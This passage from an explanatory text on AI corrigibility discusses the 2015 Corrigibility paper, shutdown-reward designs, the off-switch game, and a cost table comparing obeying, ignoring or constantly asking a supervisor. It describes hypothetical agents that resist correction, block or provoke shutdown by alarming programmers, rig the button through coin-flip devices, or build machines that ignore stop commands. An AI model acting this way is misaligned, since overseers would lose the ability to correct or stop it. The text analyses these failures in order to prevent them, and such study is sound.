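*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) made a similar argument before the off-switch game. The paper calls a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction, despite its default incentive to resist. The incentive arises because a system that maximises some goal will usually achieve less of it if someone changes the goal. The next stage of training could change a partly trained system's goal in this way.

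Soares and Fallenstein argue that uncertainty about the goal doesn't remove this problem. A system told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and try to find out, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people. They suggest that an ideal system "understands that it may be flawed", but admit that nobody is close to formalising this. The *Technical Research Agenda* of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both worked, calls for agents that "reason as if they are incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways", and lists how to achieve this as an open problem.

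Soares and colleagues also show why a reward for shutting down is hard to get right. If normal work is worth 10 and shutdown is worth 2, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the shutdown button. If shutdown is worth 20, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by alarming its programmers. They therefore examine a rule that gives the agent the same reward when it is shut down as it would have expected if nobody had pressed the button.

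This removes the agent's reason to give up anything to change the chance of a shutdown, but it can give the agent a reason to have the shutdown button pressed when things go badly. Suppose the agent will get 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected value is 5. If it builds a device that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the value it gets for shutdown becomes 10 and its expected value rises to 10. The agent also has no reason to make any machines it builds obey shutdown commands.

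The enumeration algorithm shows why it is hard to make a learner assume that its list of hypotheses is incomplete. If an engineer adds "something else is going on" to the list, and that hypothesis allows any outcome, the hypotheses will never all agree about a group of guests the learner hasn't seen before. The learner then has to reply "I don't know" to every new group, so it no longer generalises beyond the groups it has seen.

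### The price of deference

Constant deference has drawbacks in the off-switch game too. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a designer who makes the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants. The robot became more willing to wait but produced less value for the human, and value fell more steeply when the robot had more actions to choose from. Value was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched the evidence. Carey remarks that a robot that defers whenever it could be shut down undermines the reason for making it autonomous. Soares and colleagues add that an agent required to preserve its shutdown mechanism no matter what might waste resources repeatedly checking it.

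However, asking permission and obeying a stop instruction carry very different penalties. Suppose a checkpoint is right on 95% of 2,000 tasks, the supervisor is the same as before, and each question or stop carries a penalty of 1.

| Policy | Questions or stops | Errors carried out | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before every task | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Act and ignore the supervisor | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
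| Act but obey every stop | 175 | 20 | 375 |

Obeying gives by far the lowest loss, although 95 of the 175 stops are mistaken. The table leaves out the burden of supervision, and if that adds more than about 0.31 to the loss per task, the advantage disappears.

A later checkpoint that is right 99.5% of the time would do slightly better to ignore the supervisor, with a loss of 100 instead of about 128. But it would have to rely on its own estimate of its accuracy. If its estimate is 99.5% when the true figure is still 95%, ignoring the supervisor adds 625 to the loss, compared with the 28 it would save if the estimate were correct. With these numbers, ignoring the supervisor reduces the average loss only if the estimate is right more than about 96% of the time. An engineer who can't show that the estimate is that reliable has good reason to fix the response to a stop instruction in advance,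 and to use the model's confidence only for deciding when to ask.
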